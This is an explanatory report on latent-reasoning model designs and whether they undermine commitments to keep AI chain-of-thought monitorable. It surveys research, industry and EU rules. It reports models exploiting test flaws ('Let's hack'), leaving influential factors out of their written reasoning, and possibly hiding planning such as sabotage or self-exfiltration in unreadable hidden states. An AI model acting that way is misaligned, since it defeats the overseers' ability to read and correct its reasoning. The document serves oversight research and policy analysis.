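# Openly published latent-reasoning architectures and the norm of monitorable AI reasoning

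## Written reasoning, hidden states and the question at issue

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small piece at a time. In recent years developers have trained many of them to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these reasoning models do much better on mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. The intermediate text, called the chain of thought, is also useful for safety work. A person, or more often another model, can read it for signs that the model is cheating on its task, planning sabotage or following an instruction hidden in a web page. Monitorability means how well an overseer can learn from a model's outputs or internals what the model is doing and why, and the term usually refers to the chain of thought.

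Many safety researchers expect developers to preserve, test and report the monitorability of written reasoning, whether or not a rule requires it. That expectation is the norm at issue. Companies and universities have published designs that move more of the reasoning into internal numbers, which nobody can read directly. If those designs work well and developers who never accepted the norm adopt them, the norm may protect very little.

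### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers that each change it by arithmetic. The list that passes from layer to layer is called the hidden state. GPT-3, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has 96 layers and uses 12,288 numbers for every word, according to Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. One trip through all the layers, from the input tokens to a prediction, is called a forward pass.

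Inside a layer, an attention step copies information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "his" can include information about which man the sentence is about. A feed-forward step then works on each position separately. The answer forms gradually across layers. Lee and Trott describe an experiment in which researchers at Brown University asked GPT-2, an older model, for the capital of Poland and checked its best guess after each of 24 layers. The guess looked random for the first 15 layers, then settled on "Poland", and changed at the 20th to "Warsaw", the only guess a user sees.

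At the end of each pass, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again. A model with 96 layers therefore gets only 96 successive layers of work on its next token. But if it writes down an intermediate result, that result enters the next pass at the first layer and can be processed through all 96 layers. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down one's working on a hard mathematics problem.

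### A small sum, on paper and inside the model

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave language models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, what is A?" After three worked examples, the models copied out the equations and wrote B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. To find out when the values 5 and 6 first existed inside the model, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from the hidden state at one layer and one position in the text.

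Before Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote anything, the best probe recovered B about half the time and A 18% of the time. Once the model was writing, the figures rose to 100% for B and above 97% for A. Probes could reliably read B from around the point where the model wrote B = 5, but A only near the end. Eight other models showed a similar pattern. Kudo and colleagues also replaced hidden states in one run with those from another. This could change the final answer when the replaced states belonged to the written steps, but not when they belonged to the problem statement. On these sums, then, the models worked out the answer as they wrote, and the text was a fair record of the order in which they did it.

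Written reasoning can show a model's steps, but not how the model computes each one. The text contains 2 + 3 and it contains 5, but the addition happens in a forward pass that the text doesn't show. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what happened inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the layers estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

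A single forward pass can also include more than one reasoning step. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude represented Texas in its hidden states as an intermediate step to answering Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, Claude answered Sacramento. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models computed answers in their hidden states, though less so as the tasks got harder.

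### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The limit exists because information cannot move from higher layers back to lower ones. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, each layer passes information up to the next, and attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. A result that first appears at layer 60 is available to the layers above it, at this token and at later ones. Layer 5 never receives it, however many tokens follow, unless the model writes it out as a token, which enters at the bottom layer. A longer prompt does not remove the limit, because it gives each layer more information to use but adds no layers.

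Some tasks consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence, but no more than 96 of them in a row without passing through a token. If a task needs more sequential steps than 96 layers can perform, some of the intermediate results have to be in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from leading AI companies, safety organisations and universities, gives this argument as the main reason to expect that monitoring could work on hard tasks. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) later formalised the argument by measuring the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable step.

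Theorems about transformers support the same conclusion. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If it must answer at once, it can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve, meaning circuits in which the number of successive logic operations stays constant however long the input grows. Writing T intermediate tokens first lets it solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided that the lists of numbers inside it grow slowly with the length of the input. The claim that many practical problems cannot be solved by shallow circuits rests partly on widely held conjectures in complexity theory.

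Li and colleagues also trained models on four tasks to test whether the difference appears in practice. Modular addition (clock arithmetic) splits into parts that can be computed at the same time, and shallow models can learn it without writing anything. The other three tasks seem to need one step after another: combining a series of shuffles, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a logic circuit. On these, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded with few layers.

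How much a model writes also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which might mean ten steps for a thousand-token input. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the model gains more power on sequential problems. All these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so researchers have to find by experiment the point at which a particular model must start writing.

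The argument also doesn't show that people can understand what the model writes, since a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues therefore added a second claim, that humans can by default understand the chain of thought because models first learn from large amounts of human writing and continue to use words roughly as people do. They called the two claims together the externalized reasoning property. They warned that even where this property holds, the text may contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. They also left open whether the worst harms require long reasoning, but thought that acts involving planning and concealment, such as sabotage or a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control, probably do.

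### Needing to write and tending to write

A chain of thought can be informative because the model cannot do the task without it, or because the model tends to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues call these necessity and propensity. They can be told apart by making the model answer immediately. The tasks it can still do make up its no-CoT capability, and on those tasks a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write its reasoning down. That tendency has been useful, as when models that exploited flaws in a test wrote "Let's hack" before doing so. But it can fade if developers reward shorter reasoning, or if a model learns that someone is monitoring its text. Necessity is harder to train away, since a model that stopped writing its reasoning would also stop solving the task.

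A model may need to write out reasoning to reach its answer and still leave out the factor that a monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis. The model might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but use the patient's age in a single forward pass without mentioning it in the reasoning.

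To test for this, they ran the same case many times with and without a given attribute and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis. If it did so in 50% of runs with the attribute and 40% without, the attribute must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers in the runs that included it. They counted the written reasoning as necessary only where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it. On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that met this condition, and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become dependable when the factor itself requires many consecutive forward passes, as a worked-out plan to deceive presumably would, but this is still a hypothesis.

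Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, attribute such gaps to training, which shapes the chain of thought to help produce high-reward outputs but does nothing to preserve details that matter only to a monitor. When they trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, its average score for complete and legible reasoning on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output recovered over half of the loss and kept about 80% of the reduction in length. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so training alone can evidently raise or lower monitorability.

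### The argument that the norm is moot

Latent reasoning, also called neuralese in public debate, is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in hidden states instead of text. The model either takes a hidden state as its next input or runs the same layers several times. It can then complete a longer chain of dependent steps before it has to write anything, and a monitor that reads only the text may miss those steps.

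Developers have a reason to want latent reasoning because a hidden state can carry far more information than a written token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives figures of about 15 bits for a token and about 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, roughly 2,700 times as many. These figures measure capacity, and a model may not make good use of all of it. Still, Hashim reports that the prospect of better performance from a model of the same size has led some observers to fear that competition will push companies away from legible reasoning. The forum post *What is neuralese?* predicts that companies that adopt a partial form of latent reasoning will move to fuller forms unless regulation or their own employees stop them.

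Joined to the fact that much of this research is public, these expectations yield an argument against relying on the norm:

1. The norm covers only some developers. Others, here called outside developers, have accepted no commitment on monitorability.
2. Outside developers openly publish latent-reasoning designs, so that anyone can study and copy them.
3. Those designs will match or beat written reasoning.
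4. Developers will adopt them.
5. Monitors cannot read the resulting models adequately.
6. Therefore the norm is moot: keeping it no longer secures the oversight that it was meant to secure.

Several of these premises can be true to different degrees. In premise 3, "match" could mean equal scores between small models on one kind of puzzle, or equal performance and cost in the largest commercial systems, and only the latter would put much pressure on a leading company. Premise 4 could come true only among outside developers, or also among those who accepted the norm. What counts as adequate in premise 5 depends on the monitor's job, since catching some misbehaviour is much easier than showing that a model is safe.

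## What the monitorability commitments say and whom they cover

According to Premise 1, the norm covers only some developers. Whether that is true depends on what counts as being covered. People sometimes say loosely that companies have "signed" the norm, which can refer to four different acts. A researcher can co-write a paper that recommends monitorability, or a prominent scientist can endorse such a paper, but neither act binds an employer. A company can publish a commitment in its own name, which outsiders can then compare with its conduct. A law can impose a duty on a company whether or not the company agrees.

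### What the 2025 position paper asks for

Korbak and colleagues submitted their position paper on 15 July 2025 and directed its recommendations mainly at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. They recommended that developers create evaluations that show when a chain of thought is monitorable enough and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They also recommended that developers use the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

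Developers need to publish results only once credible evaluations exist, and they may stop if the evaluations "demonstrably lack safety value" for their purposes. They should "consider" monitorability alongside other tests when making decisions, then judge the overall risk. If monitorability falls during training, they "might prefer" to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. They might also decide that a small loss of monitorability is justified, for instance if training the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned.

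One of the examples concerns latent reasoning. Developers "might consider whether to proceed with a novel model architecture" that has no monitorable chain of thought, and then document the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. A company could therefore follow the suggestion and still deploy such a model, provided it considered the decision first and briefly explained it in the system card. It would not need to document the decision for a research prototype that it never deployed.

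The mild wording fits Korbak and colleagues' uncertainty about how much monitorability is enough to make a model safe in a given domain and how far unusual architectures reduce it. They also warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods. The research they wanted included work on hybrid designs, which keep some reasoning visible and do the rest in hidden states. Studying latent reasoners requires building them, so the paper does not seem to be a call to stop.

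Korbak and colleagues cite two designs as examples of latent reasoning. Both were published before anyone had made the request, so neither team could have breached it. Coconut, a method from Meta and university researchers for feeding hidden states back into a model, dates from December 2024. Huginn, a university-led model that runs the same layers repeatedly, followed in February 2025.

### Who wrote and endorsed it

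The paper has 41 authors. Eleven list their affiliation as Google DeepMind, six as OpenAI, six as the UK AI Security Institute and five as Anthropic. Joshua Saxe is the only author from Meta, and David Luan the only one from Amazon. Most of the others work at safety organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. No author is from Microsoft or a Chinese laboratory. Four other people endorsed the paper: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

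Korbak and colleagues state that the paper gives the views of the individual authors, "not necessarily of their affiliated institutions". Eleven authors from one laboratory are still some evidence of how that laboratory thinks, especially if some are senior, but even a very senior author's support does not guarantee what a company will do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, yet Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Saxe's authorship is much weaker evidence about Meta and does not bind the company.

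### An industry recommendation and companies' own statements

Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took a clearer position on architecture in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends, as "industry norms", that developers publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. The norms also include preferring, "all else equal", architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning. This preference is meant to last until interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can provide similar insight.

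That is a preference against latent reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues did not express so directly. It is easy to satisfy, though, since it applies only when all else is equal, and a company would normally switch to latent reasoning because it expected a stronger or cheaper model. The Frontier Model Forum does ask developers to count the loss of monitorability as "a significant con". It suggests that they might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It offers no comparable example for a large gain in capability, and it says other considerations may override its recommendations.

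The brief names no member companies and no company signed it, so it falls somewhere between an endorsement and a company's own commitment. A member could cite it as shared industry advice, but an outsider could not fairly accuse a member that built a latent reasoner of breaking its word.

OpenAI has made a stronger statement in its own name. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. This describes what OpenAI relies on, but it is not a promise to keep written reasoning readable. The same researchers expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent. Still, OpenAI has its own reason to protect monitorability, because its safety cases would need other evidence without it.

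Companies have also signed broader safety pledges. Six, including Meta, joined a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk.

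A company can promise audits, tests and an off switch without promising to keep its models' reasoning readable, so signing a general pledge does not by itself commit a developer to the norm. An auditor or outside tester might well ask how readable the reasoning is, though.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice is more specific and is backed by the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Under the Act, only models about as capable as the most advanced ones pose systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code to help companies show that they comply. It was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, five days before Korbak and colleagues submitted their paper.

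Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations through its AI Office (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

The most relevant provision is Measure 7.5 in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it must give the AI Office a report with the information the Office needs to understand any material change in the risks. One example is information about whether safety measures still work, such as "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". Another is a summary of any "novel architectures that materially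 improve the state of the art" in capability or computing efficiency. A successful latent-reasoning model could fit both descriptions.

These are examples of what a report might contain, and the code sets no minimum level of legibility. But a signatory whose safety measures depend on reading the chain of thought would struggle to argue that a large loss of legibility was irrelevant.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and to the chains of thought, "if available", unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. The people who run evaluations before release must also get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to chains of thought and activations (the numbers inside a running model). Access to activations matters more for a latent reasoner, since there may be little text to hand over and the company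 would not breach the code by having none.

The code's examples of good practice also mention chain of thought. Signatories might remove training data that could lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", develop ways to make written reasoning more transparent, or monitor hidden chains of thought after release. The glossary lists legible reasoning traces that represent a model's inner workings as one possible sign that an evaluation is sound. These passages present readable reasoning as useful for managing risk, but they don't require signatories to build models that reason in text.

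Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to publish monitorability results in system cards. Under the code, signatories send the detailed report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. Constantin describes the code as turning the paper's request into a filing to the AI Office. The Office can ask follow-up questions, but outside researchers may never see the part they would need to check a company's claims.

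### Whether the code could stop a latent reasoner

Under the European Commission's code, a signatory that wants to release a frontier model that does much of its reasoning in hidden states must give the AI Office a general description of the architecture and explain how it differs from the company's other models. It must also keep a detailed description ready in case the Office asks. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must first submit an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what has materially changed.

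The company would also have trouble using the code's lighter procedure for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The code bars that procedure for models with known architectural differences that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. If written reasoning had been an important safeguard for the earlier model, its loss could be such a difference.

Measure 4.2 comes closest to a prohibition. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they cannot, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict its release or withhold it. A company that had justified its earlier models by monitoring their chains of thought would need a new justification for a latent reasoner. If it had no other good evidence of safety, the measure would require it to withhold the model.

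This test applies to the risk, not the architecture. A company with good tools for reading hidden states could pass it, and signatories agree to recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, which they must describe and justify. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that providers partly set themselves, including what counts as safe and when testing may stop. Two signatories could reach different decisions about the same latent-reasoning design while each followed its own framework.

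The code has even less bearing on published research. The chapter covers models with systemic risk, so it doesn't apply to a small experimental model, whoever builds it. The chapter also has no rule against describing a new architecture in a paper. A signatory would have to assess and report the risks before releasing the weights of a frontier latent reasoner for anyone to download, but not before publishing only the method and a small demonstration model.

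The position paper, the Forum's brief and the EU code do not forbid anyone to build or publish a latent reasoner. The paper recommends that developers consider monitorability and report on it. The Forum's brief adds a preference between architectures, and the code adds duties to assess and report risk, which could block a particular release.

### Which developers are inside and outside

The safety and security chapter of the EU code is the only company-level commitment here that deals with written reasoning in any detail, so the clearest way to sort developers is by whether they have accepted it. The European Commission's list of signatories to the code includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

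| Developer | Authors on the 2025 paper | Safety and security chapter of the EU code | Status |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Google | 11 | Signed | Inside |
| OpenAI | 6 | Signed | Inside |
| Anthropic | 5 | Signed | Inside |
| Amazon | 1 | Signed | Inside |
| Microsoft | 0 | Signed | Inside |
| xAI | 0 | Signed | Inside |
| Meta | 1 | Refused | Outside |
| ByteDance | 0 | Not on the list | Outside |
| Z.ai | 0 | Not on the list | Outside |
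| SenseTime | 0 | Not on the list | Outside |

Premise 1 is therefore true, and some large developers are not covered. The most important American one is Meta, whose global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). His stated objections were to the code as a whole and did not single out chain of thought.

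Two weeks after Meta refused to sign the code, Euronews (2025) reported that the company would still have to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers who do not adhere to the code must show compliance by other means. Meta could therefore have to explain to the AI Office why a powerful latent reasoner was acceptably safe. But it has not accepted the code's specific provisions on chains of thought, and it could try to make its case in some other way.

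The Chinese companies ByteDance, Z.ai and SenseTime have no author on the position paper and do not appear on the Commission's list. TechInformed noted that the early list of signatories had no Chinese companies. The AI Act's duties would still apply to any of the three that placed a model with systemic risk on the European market, but not if it offered the model only elsewhere.

The commitments don't cover university groups either. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal co-wrote the position paper, but he did not commit his university to anything, let alone the group behind Huginn. The code's safety chapter would rarely apply to academics, because their experimental models are usually far less capable than the systems it covers.

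Microsoft, by contrast, is inside the norm because it signed the EU code, although none of its researchers co-wrote the paper. Signing the code leaves it free to publish latent-reasoning research. Developers inside the norm thus differ from those outside it in what they have agreed to assess and report, and much less in what they may invent. A company inside the norm can publish a design that a company outside it later builds at full scale, without either breaking a commitment on monitorability.

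## Reasoning by feeding hidden states back into the model

Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) is one of the standard designs for latent reasoning, and many later papers build on it or test it. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed it at Meta and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They argued that a language model spends about the same computation on every word in a chain of thought, even though most words only keep the text fluent and a few require difficult planning. They therefore let the model skip the words and feed its hidden state back in instead.

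### How Coconut works

In what Hao and colleagues call language mode, Coconut works like an ordinary model, which picks a token and feeds only that token back in at the bottom layer. In latent mode, it picks no token and feeds the top layer's hidden state, called a continuous thought, directly to the bottom layer as the next input. This works because a hidden state contains as many numbers as an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the input.

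In symbols, let e(x) be the embedding of token x, and let hₜ be the last hidden state at position t. In language mode the input at position t is e(xₜ), and in latent mode it is hₜ₋₁. Suppose that the question ends at position n with a marker that opens latent mode, and that the model then has three continuous thoughts. Its input sequence is:

e(x₁), e(x₂), …, e(xₙ), hₙ, hₙ₊₁, hₙ₊₂, e(xₙ₊₄), e(xₙ₊₅), …

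Here xₙ₊₄ is a marker that closes latent mode, and the answer follows it. Positions n+1 to n+3 contain no tokens, so a person reading the transcript sees the question and then the answer. Hao and colleagues tried closing latent mode either when a small classifier indicated that the model had finished or after a fixed number of thoughts. Both methods worked about equally well, and the researchers mostly used the fixed number.

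A model trained only on text has never received a hidden state as input, so it has to learn to use one. Hao and colleagues first trained their model on ordinary written solutions and then removed the written steps in stages. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k steps, with c thoughts for each step.

One problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, is to find how much John pays each year to have his grass cut. The grass grows half an inch a month, John has it cut from 4 inches to 2, and each cut costs $100. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. With c = 2, the first stage replaces 4 − 2 = 2 with two thoughts, and the model writes the other three steps. By the third stage, it has six thoughts and writes only 100 × 3 = 300. A final stage removes that step too, so the model goes from six thoughts straight to the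 answer.

Training scores the model only on the text that remains, not on what its thoughts contain. A thought therefore doesn't have to be a compressed version of the words it replaced, as long as it helps the model write what comes next. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model on thoughts from the start, it solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than a model that answered immediately. Coconut therefore needs written reasoning to learn from, even though the fully trained model writes none.

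### Coconut's results

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut mainly on GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Besides GSM8K, they used two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every lorpus is floral"). ProntoQA asks whether a statement is true. ProsQA, which they created for the paper, asks which of two categories something belongs to and includes more chains of inference that don't lead to the answer. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Coconut's token counts include its six continuous thoughts.

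| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| No reasoning | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut's staged training, without thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |

Written reasoning beat Coconut by almost nine points on GSM8K. Coconut doubled the score of the model that did not reason, though, and used a third as many tokens as written reasoning. On ProntoQA the two scored nearly the same, and Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points.

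For the version in the last row, Hao and colleagues removed the written steps in the same stages but put nothing in their place, and the model still scored 95.5% on ProsQA. Nearly all of the advantage over written reasoning therefore came from the staged training, and the thoughts added 1.5 points. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not have been what limited the models on the two logic tasks. The evidence that the thoughts themselves help is better on GSM8K, where the model scored 24.1% with blank "pause" tokens in their place, ten points less than Coconut.

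The benefit was smaller in larger models. With one thought per step, Coconut raised Llama 3.2-3B's GSM8K score from 26.0%, when the model answered immediately, to 31.7%. On the same comparison, Llama 3-8B's score rose only from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to switch to latent reasoning because they have had so much training on language.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) repeated the comparison in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* using GSM8K-Aug, a version of the dataset with extra training problems. With Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut scored 35.7%, compared with 59.4% for written reasoning and 30.1% for no reasoning. A related method, CODI, scored 56.0%. It also feeds hidden states back, but trains the model to match a hidden state from a version that reasons in writing. On GPT-2, CODI and written reasoning scored about the same, at 42.2%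 and 41.6%.

### The claim that a thought can hold several branches

Hao and colleagues attributed Coconut's success on ProsQA to a kind of search that written reasoning cannot do. A small puzzle shows the idea:

- Rex is a dax.
- A dax is always both a wug and a zug.
- All wugs are blickets.
- Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?

The facts form a graph in which each category is a point, with arrows to the wider categories that include it. From dax, one arrow leads to wug and another to zug. A model that reasons in writing has to name one of them next. If it writes "wug", it can go on to blicket and answer correctly, but "zug" is a dead end, where it must either go back or invent an arrow that isn't there. The GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained on written reasoning often invented an arrow.

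A continuous thought can combine both categories instead of naming one. It could contain equal parts of the numbers that represent wug and zug. In the next pass, the model could follow the arrows from both, find that wug leads to blicket and zug leads nowhere, and drop zug. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search, which advances along every branch one step at a time before committing to any of them. Researchers call a hidden state that holds several candidates this way a superposition.

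To check for such a search, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to text after one or two thoughts and measured the probability it gave to each category it might write next. In one puzzle about someone called Alex, the first step offered four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through "grimpus", another of the first-step categories. A model that had committed to lempus would have missed rorpus. Over the whole test set, the model spread probability across several candidates after the first thought and concentrated it more after the second.

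That pattern is consistent with a parallel search but does not establish one. Any language model assigns probabilities to several possible next words before the software picks one, but this does not mean the model has worked out what would come after each one.

Theory does show that such a search is possible. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer that solves graph problems this way, and *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains how Coconut's training could produce the behaviour in a simplified model. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) makes the more general point that written reasoning can work through a graph one point at a time, while latent reasoning can process all points at the same depth together if the model is large enough. These results do not establish whether real models learn to do this.

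### Later tests of the claim

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether models trained with Coconut need their latent thoughts. They trained four small pretrained models with the method, then had each answer ProsQA questions without any thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% either way. The researchers also decoded the hidden states at each step and found that the final answer dominated from the start, whereas a model that reasoned in writing favoured the correct next step first and moved to the final answer only at the end. The Coconut models had apparently learned to find the answer in a single forward pass and then copy it from thought to thought.

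Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same result with a different method. When they cut latent reasoning short on ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost never needed any of their latent thoughts to reach an answer, while models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning. They then trained models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or use latent thoughts, so that all three modes shared the same training. On both logic tasks, the Coconut models did exactly as well when they answered immediately as when they used latent thoughts.

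Models that learn latent reasoning from the beginning behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Their hidden states did represent several candidates at once, and without the latent thoughts, a two-layer model's score fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Wider hidden states helped more than extra layers. Among models of about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 numbers per hidden state scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 numbers per hidden state scored 72.4%.

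Superposition is therefore real, but so far researchers have found clear signs of it only in toy models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute its absence in other models to ordinary pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next token. They gave the pretrained model Pythia-1B artificial blends of several tokens and found that its uncertainty collapsed in the final layers. Copies of the model saved earlier in training showed that this collapse grew as training went on. If they are right, fine-tuning an existing language model is a poor way to get parallel search, and a developer who wanted it might have to pretrain a model for the purpose.

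In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a slightly more favourable account. They found that a single thought could represent several candidates for a step, but that the model dropped some before exploring them far enough to judge. They also found that closer supervision left less room for a thought to hold alternatives, while models trained with looser methods, such as Coconut, more often found a shortcut. CoLaR, a more closely supervised method that trains each thought to match an average of several written tokens, did rely on its thoughts, since its accuracy on ProsQA fell close to chance without them.

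On arithmetic the thoughts seem to contribute more, though the evidence is mixed. When Cui and colleagues overwhelmed the final thought with random noise, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K with a small Llama model fell from about 34% to about 20%, so the thoughts carried useful information, but more than half of the accuracy remained without it. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero. In several models this changed 10% to 20% of GSM8K answers or more, and some thoughts mattered much more than others. An early thought often affected the last one directly rather than through those in between, so the sequence was not simply a written argument with the words removed. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode models, however, Coconut's thoughts gave at most a one-point gain on arithmetic over answering at once, and written reasoning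 beat them by 19 points on GPT-2 and 29 on Llama.

These tests weaken one reason to expect latent reasoning to win out over written reasoning, which the argument that the norm is moot draws on. Written reasoning would have a built-in disadvantage on hard planning problems if continuous thoughts let a model explore many paths at once. Pretrained models have not yet shown that ability, and Coconut's best-known win came mostly from its training schedule.

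### Why training is slow

When a developer trains a model on written reasoning, the whole text exists in advance, so the model can process every position in one forward pass, predicting the second token from the first and the 900th from the 899 before it. Modern chips are fast because they do such work in parallel.

The model must finish each continuous thought before it can begin the next. Training Coconut on an example with n thoughts therefore takes n + 1 sequential forward passes, one for each thought and one for the remaining text. An example with six thoughts takes seven passes, while written reasoning takes one. Storing earlier calculations avoids repeating them, but the passes must still run one after another. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and replacing each token with a thought would require thousands of sequential passes per training example.

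Longer chains of thoughts can also make training unstable. When Hao and colleagues raised the number of thoughts per step from two to three, the training error jumped when training moved to its final stage, and accuracy dropped slightly.

Waiting for each step to finish matters much less after training, because ordinary models also generate one token at a time. On an Nvidia A100 chip, Coconut took 0.09 seconds per GSM8K problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning. The slowdown is therefore mainly in training, and several later designs try to avoid sequential training while keeping the faster inference.

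### Soft Thinking: mixtures of existing tokens

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used no training in *Soft Thinking*. They first tried feeding hidden states back into QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that had not been trained for this. The model solved no problems on a mathematics competition or a programming benchmark, and it ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens every time. They explain that larger models usually represent inputs and outputs differently, so a hidden state from the last layer is not a usable input to the first.

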